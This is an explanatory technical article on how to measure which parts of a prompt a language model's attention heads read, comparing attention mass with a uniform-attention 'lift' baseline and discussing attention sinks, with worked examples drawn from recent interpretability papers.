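# Measuring which parts of its prefix a token reads: attention mass against a uniform baseline, and the problem with reporting the most attentive head

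## What does it mean to say that a token reads part of its prefix?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, computing each from the tokens before it. Those earlier tokens often come from different sources. In a shop's customer-service assistant, for example, the shop writes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions. The shop's software adds a document, such as the returns policy, and a customer types a question. The model then starts to answer. Which of these three parts did the answer's first token read?

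Anyone who wants to know why a model ignored an instruction or misreported a document faces this question, and it is still open for long conversations. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a study of attention in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, lists the role of the system prompt over a long transcript among its questions for future work.

At every step, a transformer, the kind of network behind these models, gives each earlier token an attention weight. Researchers can add up the weights that fall on the policy, and the sum seems to measure how much the model reads the policy at that step. Its meaning depends on where the weights come from.

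### Where attention weights come from

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe each layer as an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network. Both add their results to the token's vector, and the running total is the token's representation. The feed-forward network processes each token separately. Only the attention step moves information between tokens, so any information the answer token has from the returns policy came through attention in one or more layers.

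Each attention step consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head uses its own learned matrices to compute three vectors from every token's representation: a query, a key and a value. To score each token against a given token, called the query token, the head computes the dot product of the query token's query vector and each token's key vector, multiplying them entry by entry and adding the products. It then divides each dot product by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key vector, to keep the scores from growing too large. A higher score means a closer match between query and key.

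The query token must not attend to the tokens after it, because they do not exist yet when the model is generating text. The causal mask prevents this by setting their scores to minus infinity. The query token's prefix is every token it can attend to, from the start of the text up to and including itself, so in a prefix of n tokens the query token is the nth. Researchers also call a prefix token a "key" when they are treating it as something the query token can attend to.

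The head now has n scores, s₁ to sₙ, and a function called softmax turns them into weights:

aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

Every weight is positive because exponentials are positive, and the weights sum to one because their numerators add up to the denominator they share. The head then multiplies each token's value vector by its weight and adds the products, a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ. A final matrix transforms this sum before the head adds it to the query token's representation.

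The phrase "the answer's first token" can mislead, because the model predicts each token from the representation of the token before it. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) also notes this dependence on the final position. The weights used to choose the first answer token are therefore in the row for the last token of the prompt. The first answer token becomes a query token only when the model chooses the second. The difference hardly matters over a long answer, but for a one-word answer it determines which row of weights to look at.

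There are a great many rows. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of the two models has 36 layers with 64 query heads each. That makes 2,304 heads, and 2,304 separate rows of weights for every query token. (In this model groups of eight heads share their keys and values. Each still has its own queries, and therefore its own row.)

### One row, worked through

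Suppose the whole prompt is six tokens long. The system prompt is "Answer briefly", the document is "Snow melts" and the question is "Why?". The question mark is a separate token, and it is the query token. The scores in this example are invented.

| Token | Region | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | system prompt | 2.0 | 7.389 | 0.405 |
| briefly | system prompt | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.055 |
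| Snow | document | 1.0 | 2.718 | 0.149 |
| melts | document | 1.5 | 4.482 | 0.246 |
| Why | question | 0.5 | 1.649 | 0.090 |
| ? | question | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.055 |
| Total | | | 18.238 | 1.000 |

A region is any marked set of tokens in the prefix. The attention mass on a region is the sum of one head's weights from the query token to the region's tokens. The document's mass is 0.149 + 0.246 = 0.395. The system prompt's is 0.460 and the question's is 0.145, and the three masses sum to one because the regions cover the prefix without overlapping.

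If the score of "Answer" rises from 2.0 to 3.0 and everything else stays the same, the mass on the document falls from 0.395 to 0.233, even though the match between the question mark and the document is unchanged. For this reason, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues describe attention as a competition between positions in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025). They add that explaining why a head attended to one position may require knowing why it did not attend to the others.

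Softmax also assigns attention when nothing in the prefix matches the query even slightly. If all six scores are −5, every token receives one sixth of the weight, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores, and the document gets a mass of 0.333. Wang (2026), in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*, lists this as a basic gap in softmax attention, since a head's weights must sum to one even when no position is worth reading. Trained models often put the spare weight on the first token, which then acts as an attention sink. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) examined a small model that had something to fetch only at a trigger token, and found that at all other tokens nearly all the weight went to position one.

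Some current models compute the attention row differently from the textbook. OpenAI gave each head in gpt-oss a learned number b and added exp(b) to the softmax denominator, which lets a head attend to nothing. With b = 2, the denominator in the table would grow from 18.238 to 25.627, the six weights would sum to 0.712, and the document's mass would be 0.281. Attention layers in gpt-oss alternate between full attention and a window of 128 tokens. In a windowed layer the prefix is at most 128 tokens long, so a system prompt several thousand tokens back gets a weight of exactly zero, however relevant it may be.

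Tan, Shen and colleagues explain in their survey *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) that linear attention folds the past into a running state from which the model cannot retrieve individual tokens. A linear attention layer has no softmax row to sum. In a hybrid model, which mixes softmax and linear attention layers, attention mass describes only the softmax layers.

### Three things "reads" can mean

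In the simplest sense, a token reads part of its prefix when an attention head puts weight on that part. Attention mass measures only this, for one head at one position. It is exact, and it takes little computation for anyone who can run the model and inspect its internals.

When most people say that a token reads part of its prefix, they mean that information from that part ended up in the token's representation. This is a stronger claim than saying that the token put attention weight there. Elhage and colleagues stress that separate parts of a head determine which tokens it moves information from and what information it moves. The queries and keys determine the first, and the value vectors and output matrix determine the second. Attention weight alone therefore doesn't establish the stronger claim, since a head can put heavy weight on a token and move little information from it.

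A token can also get information about an earlier token indirectly, by attending to a third token that already carries it. Kamath and colleagues traced an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". Some heads first copied the fact that the preceding word was "Aunt" onto the first "Sally" token. Other heads at the second "Aunt" then attended to "Sally", partly because the model had by then marked that token as the name of an aunt or uncle, and copied the name to their own position. The representation they read at "Sally" therefore included information from earlier in the prompt as well as the word itself.

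HeadVis describes a head that, in a passage about a trip to Zambia, attended from "Ivory" (in "Ivory Coast") to the word "a" with a weight of 0.87. The word itself doesn't explain that weight. Luger and colleagues traced it to an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia-related information into the representation of "a". When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight dropped to 0.08. Adding up weights by region would have credited the region containing "a", even though part of what drew the weight came from a name elsewhere in the text.

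The same thing can happen in the shop's prompt. The customer's question comes after the policy, so the question's tokens can attend to the policy in the early layers and contain some of its content by the later ones. If the answer token then attends to the question, it may pick up policy content indirectly, and its attention mass on the policy will not reflect this.

Finally, "the token read the policy" can mean that the output would have been different without the policy. This is a causal claim, so testing it takes an experiment. In the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" signal at the "Sally" token, only where the relevant heads computed their scores. The model's answer changed from "Sally" to generic aunt names, even though the text of the prompt stayed the same. Deleting the region or overwriting it with filler is a less precise way to run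 the same kind of test.

An output can fail to depend on a region even when information flowed from it. If the policy allows thirty days for returns and the model would have guessed thirty days anyway, deleting the policy doesn't change the answer, however much information from it reached the answer token. The answer can also depend on the policy when the answer token puts no attention weight on it, because information from the policy can reach the answer token through the question's tokens.

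### How researchers divide the prefix

Reporting attention mass requires dividing the prefix into regions. This is fairly easy for chat models because their input is already divided into messages. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, for example, uses special tokens to mark where each message starts and stops, and labels the message's author as system, developer, user, assistant or tool. These special tokens can also receive attention, so a careful researcher states which region they belong to. Researchers working with long text divide the prefix more finely. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) divides its prompts into a system instruction, a long context, a question and a further instruction, and splits the context into segments of roughly 2,000 tokens.

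In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied driving models that receive a camera image and a written prompt, write out some reasoning and then give a decision. They divided everything before the decision into three regions (image tokens, prompt tokens and tokens the model had generated) and averaged the attention mass on each region over all layers and heads. They also measured dependence by replacing the written reasoning with padding of the same length and recording how far the log-probability of the correct decision fell.

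| Task | Image | Prompt | Generated tokens | Fall in log-probability without the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation decision | 17.96% | 34.58% | 47.46% | 1.81 |
| Target path | 17.21% | 35.94% | 46.85% | 0.09 |

The two tasks have nearly the same attention results, but removing the reasoning affects them very differently. If the logarithm is natural, the reasoning made the correct navigation decision about six times as probable on average, and the correct path only about 9 per cent more probable.

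The two log-probabilities are not quite comparable, because one task asks for a single command and the other for a series of waypoints. The generated tokens are also not all reasoning. When Lin and colleagues trained the navigation model to give its decision first and explain afterwards, generated tokens still drew 22.59% of the attention, although the model had not yet written any reasoning. Even so, the table makes it hard to treat attention mass as a measure of influence. Lin and colleagues call their attention figures descriptive and warn that the weights show where a model attends, not necessarily what it uses.

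For models that answer questions about images, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *RAVE*, divided the prefix into the system prompt, the image, the question and the answer so far. They too averaged over all layers and heads, and they tracked the attention mass on each region as the answer grew. In two models from the Qwen family, the mass on the image fell steadily while the mass on the answer rose, which they take as a sign that the models were relying less on the image and more on their own earlier words. In one of the two, a noticeable share stayed on the default system prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which contains almost nothing useful for solving a problem from a diagram.

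The drift may be real, and Leng and colleagues cite several earlier reports of it. But the answer region starts empty and gains a token at every step, while the image stays the same size. *SAGE* (2026), which uses attention from a question to select the relevant parts of a document, notes that a token's attention score reflects both its relevance and the number of tokens sharing the fixed total. Some of the rise in the answer's mass would have happened even if every head had spread its weight evenly over the prefix.

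## How is attention to a region compared with uniform attention?

A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token in an n-token prefix a weight of 1/n. A region R of |R| tokens then gets a mass of |R|/n, which is its token share. In a 1,000-token prompt, such a head gives 5% of its attention to a 50-token question and 80% to an 800-token document. Raw mass therefore favours long regions and regions that grow, like the answers that Leng and colleagues tracked.

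Raw attention mass can distort comparisons between tasks. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training*, measured it in VILA-U, a model that answers questions about images and generates images. When the model answered questions, image tokens received about 30% of the attention in the first layer and under 10% in the middle and late layers. When it generated images, the image tokens it had already produced typically received 30% to 60%. They concluded that late layers hardly need image tokens to answer questions but depend on them to generate images.

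Length can't explain the fall across layers in the first task, because the number of image tokens is the same in every layer. The contrast between the tasks is harder to read. Image tokens usually far outnumber text tokens in this kind of training, as Chen and colleagues note, so late in generation almost the whole prefix consists of image tokens. Uniform attention might give them 90%, and 30% to 60% would then be a low figure. (The conclusion may still be right. Image quality dropped noticeably when Chen and colleagues stopped a single middle layer from attending to image tokens during generation.)

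Dividing the mass by the token share removes the advantage of length. The result is the lift:

lift(R) = mass(R) / (|R|/n)

A lift of 1 means the region gets as much attention as it would if attention were uniform. Suppose a head puts 6% of its attention on a 200-token system prompt. In a 1,000-token prefix, the system prompt's token share is 20%, so the lift is 0.06/0.2 = 0.3. In a 20,000-token prefix, the token share is 1%, so the same 6% gives a lift of 6.

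*Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) calls the formula attention lift. *EWAM* (2026), a paper on a robot-control model from Yinwang Intelligent Technology, calls it attention enrichment.

### Ceilings and averages

Lift is also the average weight of the region's tokens divided by the average weight of all tokens in the prefix. The first average is the region's mass divided by |R|, and the second is 1/n. This makes lift useful for judging weights that look negligible.

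Kawata and Suzuki (2026), in *Transformers as Measure-Theoretic Associative Memory*, found average attention weights of around 10⁻⁴ in a small model with one attention layer of four heads. They gave it sequences of 5,000 tokens, each carrying one of two tags, followed by a query token that also carried a tag. To predict the right number, the model had to use the tokens whose tag matched the query's, about half of them. Kawata and Suzuki explain that the weights should be read on the scale of uniform attention, which would give each of the 5,000 tokens 2 × 10⁻⁴.

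In two of the heads, tokens with the matching tag had an average weight of 4 × 10⁻⁴, which is a lift of 2. That sounds modest, but no head could have done better. Since mass can't exceed 1, lift can't exceed n/|R|, and when the region is half of the prefix this ceiling is 2. These two heads put practically all their attention on the matching tokens. A third head put practically all of it on the other half, and the fourth was close to uniform, with a lift of 0.98 on the matching tokens. (The model did use the query. When Kawata and Suzuki swapped query tokens between examples, its mean squared error rose from 0.014 to 0.775.)

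The lift of the 200-token system prompt has a ceiling of 5 in the shorter prefix and 100 in the longer one. A lift of 2 therefore means the prompt receives 40% of the attention in the shorter prefix and 2% in the longer one. A region's mass is its lift divided by its ceiling.

Lifts are also tied to each other. If regions R₁, R₂ and so on cover the prefix without overlapping, then multiplying each region's lift by its token share gives its mass, and the masses sum to one:

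(|R₁|/n) × lift(R₁) + (|R₂|/n) × lift(R₂) + … = 1

The average lift, weighted by token share, is therefore always exactly 1. In the six-token prompt from the worked example ("Answer briefly", "Snow melts", "Why?"), each region has a third of the tokens. The lifts are 1.38 for the system prompt, 1.18 for the document and 0.44 for the question, and their average is 1. When the score of "Answer" rises from 2.0 to 3.0, the system prompt's lift rises to 2.04, while the document's falls to 0.70 and the question's to 0.26. A fall in a region's lift, like a fall in its mass, may thus be caused by a change in another region.

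The heads in gpt-oss can leave part of their weight unassigned, in which case the lifts average to the total the head did assign. That total was 0.712 in the earlier example, so every region could have had a lift below 1. In a windowed layer, n should count only the tokens inside the window. A system prompt wholly outside the window then has zero mass and zero token share, so its lift is undefined. Using the full prefix length instead gives a lift of 0, which makes it look as if the head could attend to the system prompt but gave it no weight.

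### Ratio, difference or logarithm

Lift doesn't show how much of the head's attention goes to the region, so it makes sense to report mass and token share alongside it. Readers can calculate any one of the three from the other two, but they can't recover mass or token share from lift alone.

Some researchers may prefer to subtract the token share from the mass instead of dividing by it, and others may take the logarithm of the lift. The table compares these options for the system prompt example and for two invented regions with a lift of 2.

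| Token share | Mass | Lift | Mass minus share | log₂ of lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 0.3 | −14 points | −1.74 |
| 1% | 6% | 6 | +5 points | +2.58 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 | +0.1 points | +1 |
| 40% | 80% | 2 | +40 points | +1 |

The difference measures how much attention has moved relative to the uniform baseline, and the differences sum to zero over a full set of regions. It distinguishes the last two rows, which have the same lift. But it tends to be small for short regions. A ten-token instruction in a 20,000-token prefix has a token share of 0.05%, so if a head gives it twenty times the uniform amount, the difference is still less than one percentage point.

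The logarithm makes lifts above and below the uniform baseline easier to compare. Lifts below 1 all fall between 0 and 1, while those above 1 can run into the hundreds, so on a chart a region at half the uniform amount looks much closer to the baseline than a region at double. On a base-2 logarithmic scale they sit at −1 and +1. However, a lift of zero has no logarithm, and tiny weights produce large negative values. For two of the heads in Kawata and Suzuki's model, the average weights on one of the tag groups were about 10⁻¹⁹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁷. Both are practically zero, yet the logarithms of their lifts are roughly −50 and −76.

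The plain ratio with the mass beside it is the easiest to read for most purposes. The logarithm is better for charts, provided the researcher sets and states a floor for very small values.

### Comparing a region with others of its kind

Uniform attention over the whole prefix isn't always the right comparison. Suppose the shop's returns policy has twenty sections of 100 tokens each, in a prefix of 10,000 tokens, and the customer asks about refunds. A head puts 4% of its attention on the policy, including 1% on the refunds section. That section has 1% of the prefix's tokens, so its lift is 1, which suggests that the head attends to it no more than to average text. But the policy's lift is only 0.2, and within the policy the refunds section has 5% of the tokens and gets 25% of the attention.

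Conditional lift captures this. For a region R inside a larger region C, it is R's share of C's attention divided by R's share of C's tokens:

conditional lift = [mass(R)/mass(C)] / (|R|/|C|) = lift(R)/lift(C)

If a region receives 0.25 of the attention and would receive 0.05 under uniform attention, the ratio is 0.25/0.05 = 5, out of a possible 20. This ratio suits tasks where a model must pick an entry from a long list, such as finding the right diagnosis code for a patient's notes.

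For a single head, conditional lift depends only on the scores inside C, because the prefix length and the softmax denominator cancel. Sinks elsewhere in the prefix therefore can't affect it. In the six-token prompt, "melts" has a conditional lift of 1.25 within the document, and raising the score of "Answer" doesn't change that. But conditional lift doesn't show whether the head attends to C at all. If the policy got 0.01% of the attention instead of 4%, the refunds section could still have a conditional lift of 5, so the mass on C should be reported alongside the lift.

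A related measure compares two regions with each other. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the average weight of image tokens by the average weight of text tokens, after averaging over all layers and heads. It uses averages because the text grows as the model writes and the image doesn't. The ratio equals the image's lift divided by the text's, since the 1/n in each cancels, but it doesn't determine either lift on its own. If image and text make up the whole prefix, a ratio of 0.5 means an image lift of 0.83 when the image has 80% of the tokens, and 0.56 when it has 20%.

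Kang and colleagues use the ratio to control how a model reasons about a picture. While the ratio is high, the model takes a probability-weighted blend of word vectors as its next input, and when the ratio drops, the model writes out ordinary words. Because the level of attention to the image varies from case to case, they compare the ratio at each step with its value at the first step of the current phase, rather than with 1, the value at which image and text tokens get equal weight on average. This is a sensible way to use a length-corrected measure to detect changes in attention, and it doesn't require uniform attention to be a realistic baseline.

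### What the correction changes: a robot-control model

The robot-control model in *EWAM* uses a camera image and a written instruction to predict the next video frames and generate the robot's movements. In each of its 30 layers, the tokens that represent the movements can attend to five regions: the instruction, the camera image as processed by a vision-language model, the current video frame, the predicted future frames, and the movement tokens themselves. *EWAM* measures attention from the movement tokens on one sequence from each of 50 simulated tasks to find where in the network attention shifts from the current image to the predicted future.

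The future frames take up 240 tokens and the image takes up 120, so the future frames receive more raw attention mass than the image whenever the average future token gets more than half the weight of the average image token.

| Layers | Image mass | Future-frame mass | Image lift | Future-frame lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 (average) | 36.75% | 9.58% | 1.74 | 0.23 |
| 12 | 21.48% | 21.15% | 1.02 | 0.50 |
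| 13 | 13.37% | 24.85% | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| 14 | 11.09% | 28.96% | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| 16–29 (average) | 1.31% | 11.79% | 0.06 | 0.28 |

The future frames overtake the image at layer 13 by raw mass and at layer 14, only one layer later, by lift. The source still changes around that depth in 49 of the 50 tasks, so the finding doesn't depend on the future frames being longer.

Even at layer 14, where the future frames hold more than twice the image's mass, their lift is only 0.69, meaning they get 69% of the attention they would get if it were uniform. The 21 movement tokens make up less than 4% of the total but take 59% of the attention in the last ten layers, a lift of about 16. Since the average lift, weighted by region length, has to be 1, such a high lift in a short region pushes most of the others below 1.

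The model makes substantial use of the future frames. Blocking the movement tokens from attending to them in layers 10 to 19 reduced the robot's success rate from 92.8% to 3.55%. Blocking the current video frame in the same layers reduced it only to 81.4%.

A network can also fail because an input it always relies on is missing, whatever that input contained. To test for this, the researchers kept the future-frame pathway open but filled it with keys and values saved from a different run of the same task. Successful runs fell from 25 out of 25 to 4. In one task, the robot first reached with the arm that had been correct in the other run. The content of the future frames therefore mattered a great deal, even though their lift never exceeded 0.69 in the reported figures.

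The dependence is specific to that trained model. A version trained from the start without access to video in layers 10 to 19 succeeded 78% of the time, compared with 83% for a full model trained the same way.

### Lift in a growing conversation

Jun and colleagues applied lift to language models that play fictional characters, some from well-known films and series and others newly invented. In long conversations, the models gradually lost their advantage on the famous characters. To find out why, Jun and colleagues examined attention in one model, Qwen3-8B. They divided the prefix into the character's profile, the conversation history and the model's own generated text. They then measured attention from the last generated token, averaged over heads, mainly in the final layer.

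| Region | Characters | Lift at 6 turns | Lift at 24 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | famous | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Profile | invented | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| History | famous | 3.57 | 1.78 |
| History | invented | 2.87 | 1.43 |
| Generated text | famous | 65.06 | 72.46 |
| Generated text | invented | 56.36 | 63.76 |

Jun and colleagues conclude that as a conversation gets longer, the model relies less on the dialogue and more on its own output and stored knowledge, especially for famous characters. The lifts support this less strongly than they seem to, because the regions change length and the table doesn't list their attention masses or token shares.

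The dialogue history's lift halves between 6 and 24 turns, but the history also gets longer. If its share of the prefix doubled, its attention mass stayed the same and was spread over more tokens.

The generated text has the opposite problem. A lift of 65 is possible only for a region that makes up less than 1.6% of the prefix, so the region is probably just the reply in progress, including the query token and its nearest neighbours, which often draw heavy attention in any text. The lift rises by 11% for famous characters, but if replies stay about the same length while eighteen more turns of dialogue make the prefix more than 11% longer, the mass on the reply has fallen. When a short region's mass holds steady, its lift rises with prefix length, as with the 200-token system prompt.

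Prefix length may also explain part of the gap between famous and invented characters. The famous characters' profiles average 622 words and the invented ones 551, a difference of 13%. A longer profile makes the prefix longer, which raises the lift of every other region whose length and attention mass stay the same. The lift on generated text is 11% to 15% higher for famous characters at each of the four conversation lengths that Jun and colleagues tested. The profile is only part of the prefix, so its extra length can't explain the whole gap, but nobody can tell how much it leaves unexplained without the attention masses.

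Measuring lift only at the final layer limits the result further. The last token may already have picked up information from the profile in earlier layers, so a profile lift of 0.7 at the final layer is compatible with heavy attention to the profile earlier on. Jun and colleagues also measured depth, using the layer by which a region has received 95% of its total attention summed over layers. For the history they report values between 0.16 and 0.59, but their definition numbers the layers from 1, so values below 1 are hard to interpret.

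In the robot-control model, the camera image's lift is 1.74 in the first ten layers but averages 0.06 in the last fourteen, so measuring only the late layers would suggest that the model doesn't use the image. Blocking the image and the instruction together in the first ten layers lowered the robot's success rate by 16 percentage points.

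## When is uniform attention a misleading baseline?

Lift compares a head's attention with an even spread, but trained heads don't spread their attention evenly even when the content of the text makes no difference to them. Whatever the text, they put a large part of their attention on a few sink tokens and much of the rest on the tokens just before the query token. A region far from both can have a lift well below 1 even when its content has no effect on the head, so a lift below 1 doesn't show that the region's content turned attention away from it.

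### Where the attention goes

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, an open-weight language model. He ran the model on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels and recorded the attention from 102,400 query tokens. He first excluded the sinks, which he defined broadly: the marker at the beginning of the sequence, the first 64 positions of each passage, every newline, and any key that received more than 5% of the passage's attention. Together they held 59.8% of all attention. Their share was 84% at layer 2 and between 35% and 39% at layers 0 and 13.

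He then sorted the remaining attention by the position of the key relative to the query token.

| Where the non-sink attention went | Share |
|---|---|
| The query token itself | 7.2% |
| The previous token | 8.1% |
| 2 to 8 tokens back | 18.1% |
| 9 to 16 tokens back | 6.4% |
| 17 to 64 tokens back | 12.7% |
| Content words 65 or more tokens back | 18.4% |
| Function words and punctuation 65 or more tokens back | 17.3% |
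| Matches with earlier text, and structural tokens such as sentence starts | 11.7% |

About half of the non-sink attention (52.5%) therefore stayed within the nearest 64 tokens.

Now take a query token at the end of such a passage, and a 200-token region several hundred tokens back. The sinks leave about 40% of the attention, and half of that goes to the nearest 64 tokens. The other 1,984 tokens share the remaining 20%. If the heads have no preference among them, the region gets 0.2 × 200/1,984 = 2.0% of the attention. Its token share is 200/2,048 = 9.8%, so its lift is about 0.2. (The last row of the table doesn't give distances. If all of that attention were nearby too, the lift would be about 0.15.)

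In this model, an average piece of distant text has a lift of 0.2. A researcher who found that lift for a document might mistakenly report that the model gave it unusually little attention.

The lift also changes from layer to layer. Oskin found that the mix of non-sink attention hardly varies with depth, but the sinks' share varies a lot. The same calculation gives the region a lift of about 0.08 at layer 2 and about 0.3 at layer 13. On a chart of lift by layer, a reader could easily mistake the depth of this roughly fourfold rise for the depth at which the model starts to use the document.

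Short regions next to the query token have the opposite problem. The query token and the eight tokens before it make up 0.44% of the tokens but get 33.4% of the non-sink attention, or 13% of all attention, which is a lift of about 31. This makes the lifts of 56 to 72 that Jun and colleagues found for a role-playing model's own generated text look less remarkable.

A region that contains the first token can score high without the model reading any of its words. Qiu and colleagues measured a 15-billion-parameter model in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention, averaged over layers (cited in Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*). If that token belongs to a 200-token system prompt in a 2,000-token prefix, it alone gives the prompt a lift of about 4.7.

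This matters a lot for system prompts because they usually come first. An attention sink may explain the attention that Leng and colleagues found on a nearly empty default prompt, but we can't confirm this from their figures.

Oskin's percentages shouldn't be applied to much longer texts. In *Scale-invariant attention*, Anson, Wang and Aitchison (2025) looked at the share of attention going to the latest 100 tokens, using scores sampled from models they had trained. With standard attention, this share fell quickly towards zero as the context grew. Each nearby token may still get more attention than a distant one, but there are so many distant tokens that together they take most of the total. A baseline for a 100,000-token conversation has to come from conversations of about that length.

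### Why sinks form, and what newer models change

The causal mask makes the first token a natural place for a head to put attention weight it doesn't need elsewhere. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out that every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself and so receives no information from other tokens.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) suggests that this arrangement might be useful because weight on a sink slows the mixing of information between tokens at each attention step. Too much mixing over many layers would blur the tokens' representations together. The paper argues that larger models and models trained on longer texts should have stronger sinks, and reports that 80% of the heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong ones.

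Rizwan and colleagues tested what causes attention sinks to form. They trained a small model, with eight layers and about a million parameters, to find a value hidden in filler text and return it at the end. In one version, they also trained the model to predict the next token at every position. In the other, they trained it only on the final answer. The first token received 31.6% of the attention in the version trained at every position and 4.9% in the other. They conclude that sinks form because the model must produce an output at many positions where there is nothing useful to read.

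The direction of this result is convincing, since the lowest of the three runs with full training (8.9%) was above the highest of the three without it (5.1%). However, neither version learned the task well. They gave the right value 32% and 33% of the time, while returning any value from the text would have scored 25%. The result therefore doesn't show that sinks play no part in successful retrieval.

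Newer architectures give heads another way to do nothing. gpt-oss does this with the learned number in its softmax denominator. Gated attention does it by multiplying each head's output by a learned value between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. According to figures that Rizwan and colleagues reproduce, Qiu and colleagues' gate cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%. When all heads shared one gate value, the first token still received 30.1%. Kimi K3, a recent model with a million-token window, uses gated attention in 24 of its 93 layers and linear attention in the other 69.

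A gated model is only somewhat easier to compare with uniform attention. If its sinks take 5% of the attention and half of the rest still goes to the nearest 64 tokens, the distant 200-token region from the example has a lift of about 0.5, well below 1.

Gating also makes attention weights harder to interpret, because the gate acts after the head has computed them. A head can spread its attention over a document and then have its output multiplied by almost zero. In an ungated model, the sink shows that the head is mostly idle, but a gated model's attention row doesn't show this, so a researcher also needs to record the gate values. These are often small, and averaged 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model.

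Rizwan and colleagues' results don't settle whether a model with a smaller sink reads the rest of its context more evenly. They say that the two move independently, based on comparing their small model with a gated version whose gate stayed mostly open, with an average value of 0.686. The gated model put slightly less attention on the first token but, they say, favoured the end of the context more strongly. Their text and table conflict on this. In the text, the gated model's recall rises from about 22% for facts in the first tenth of a 768-token context to 50% for facts in the last tenth. In the table, it is 35.7% in the first quarter and 35.9% in the last, while the ungated model's rises from 20.6% to 35.8%. By the table, then, the gated model was more even. The difference in sink size was also well within the variation between training runs, and they call the gate comparison inconclusive.

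A simpler reason to keep the two apart is that the sink's mass determines how much attention is left for other tokens but doesn't constrain how the head divides it among them.

For the same reason, a sink's own lift is a poor guide to how much it distorts other lifts. In the small ungated model, the first token's lift rose from 30 at 96 tokens to 97 at 768, while its mass fell from 31.6% to 12.6%. The average lift of all the other tokens is (1 − m)/(1 − 1/n), where m is the sink's mass, so it rose from 0.69 to 0.88, closer to the uniform baseline of 1. The sink therefore distorted the other lifts less in the longer text, although Rizwan and colleagues read its rising lift as a sign that the sink gets worse with length.

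### Taking the sinks out

The most direct remedy is to remove the sink tokens and rescale the remaining weights so that they sum to one. If S is the set of sinks, and R′ is the region without any sinks it contains, then:

sink-corrected lift(R) = [mass(R′) / (1 − mass(S))] / [|R′| / (n − |S|)]

This is the conditional lift of R′ within the non-sink tokens. Under softmax, the rescaled weights equal those the head would have if the sinks were masked out and every other score stayed the same.

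If a head puts 46.7% of its attention on the first token of the 200-token system prompt and 1% on the other 199 combined, the prompt's plain lift is 4.8 and its sink-corrected lift is 0.19. The correction raises the lift of the distant region in Oskin's passages from 0.2 to 0.5. That region receives 2.0% of all attention but 5.0% of the non-sink attention, and it contains 10.1% of the non-sink tokens if there are 64 sink tokens. The correction also removes most of the difference between layers 2 and 13, but it doesn't correct for the attention that goes to nearby tokens.

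Anyone reporting the corrected lift should also report the sinks' attention mass. In Oskin's census, a quarter of the heads put at least 90% of their attention on sinks for at least 22.6% of query tokens. In those rows the correction multiplies every remaining weight by at least ten, so a region can get a high lift from a head that put little attention on anything except the sinks.

The correction assumes that attention to a sink isn't a way of reading the prompt. The causal mask prevents a fixed marker at the start of the text from attending to any later token, so its representation is the same in front of every prompt and contains nothing about the prompt. Sinks later in the text may contain information about it. *BOS Summary* (2026) notes that in models that process images and text, sinks also form on image patches that contain little information. It cites an argument that sinks in these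 models encode global information that affects what the model writes.

A large sink also doesn't prove that a head is idle. *Spectral Geometry of Attention* (Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov, 2026) shows a head that puts substantial weight on its sink and still moves different information to different tokens. Discarding such heads from the measurement would be a mistake.

### Which tokens count as sinks?

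The result depends heavily on which tokens the researcher removes. Oskin's rules suited his purpose of describing attention over ordinary prose, but some would cause problems in a study of prompts.

Excluding the first 64 positions is harmless when they hold an arbitrary stretch of a novel, but in a chat prompt they may hold the entire system prompt, and excluding them would remove the text the researcher is studying.

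Excluding every newline goes further than Oskin's data support. He measured the size of each token's representation at layer 2, because sinks have unusually large ones. The opening marker's was 614 times the median token's, and the first newline's was 712 times. The second, third and tenth newlines had representations of about ordinary size, as did the median of 502 newlines. Later newlines might attract attention for some other reason, but by this test they aren't sinks. Tables and code contain many newlines, which may help the model keep track of their structure.

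The 5% threshold needs the most care. Oskin worded it as a share of "the window's mass", which suggests a total over many query tokens. Used that way, it finds keys that attract attention from throughout the window. If a researcher applies it separately to each query token's row, it also removes strong, specific reads. It would have discarded the 0.87 attention weight from "Ivory" that Luger and colleagues traced.

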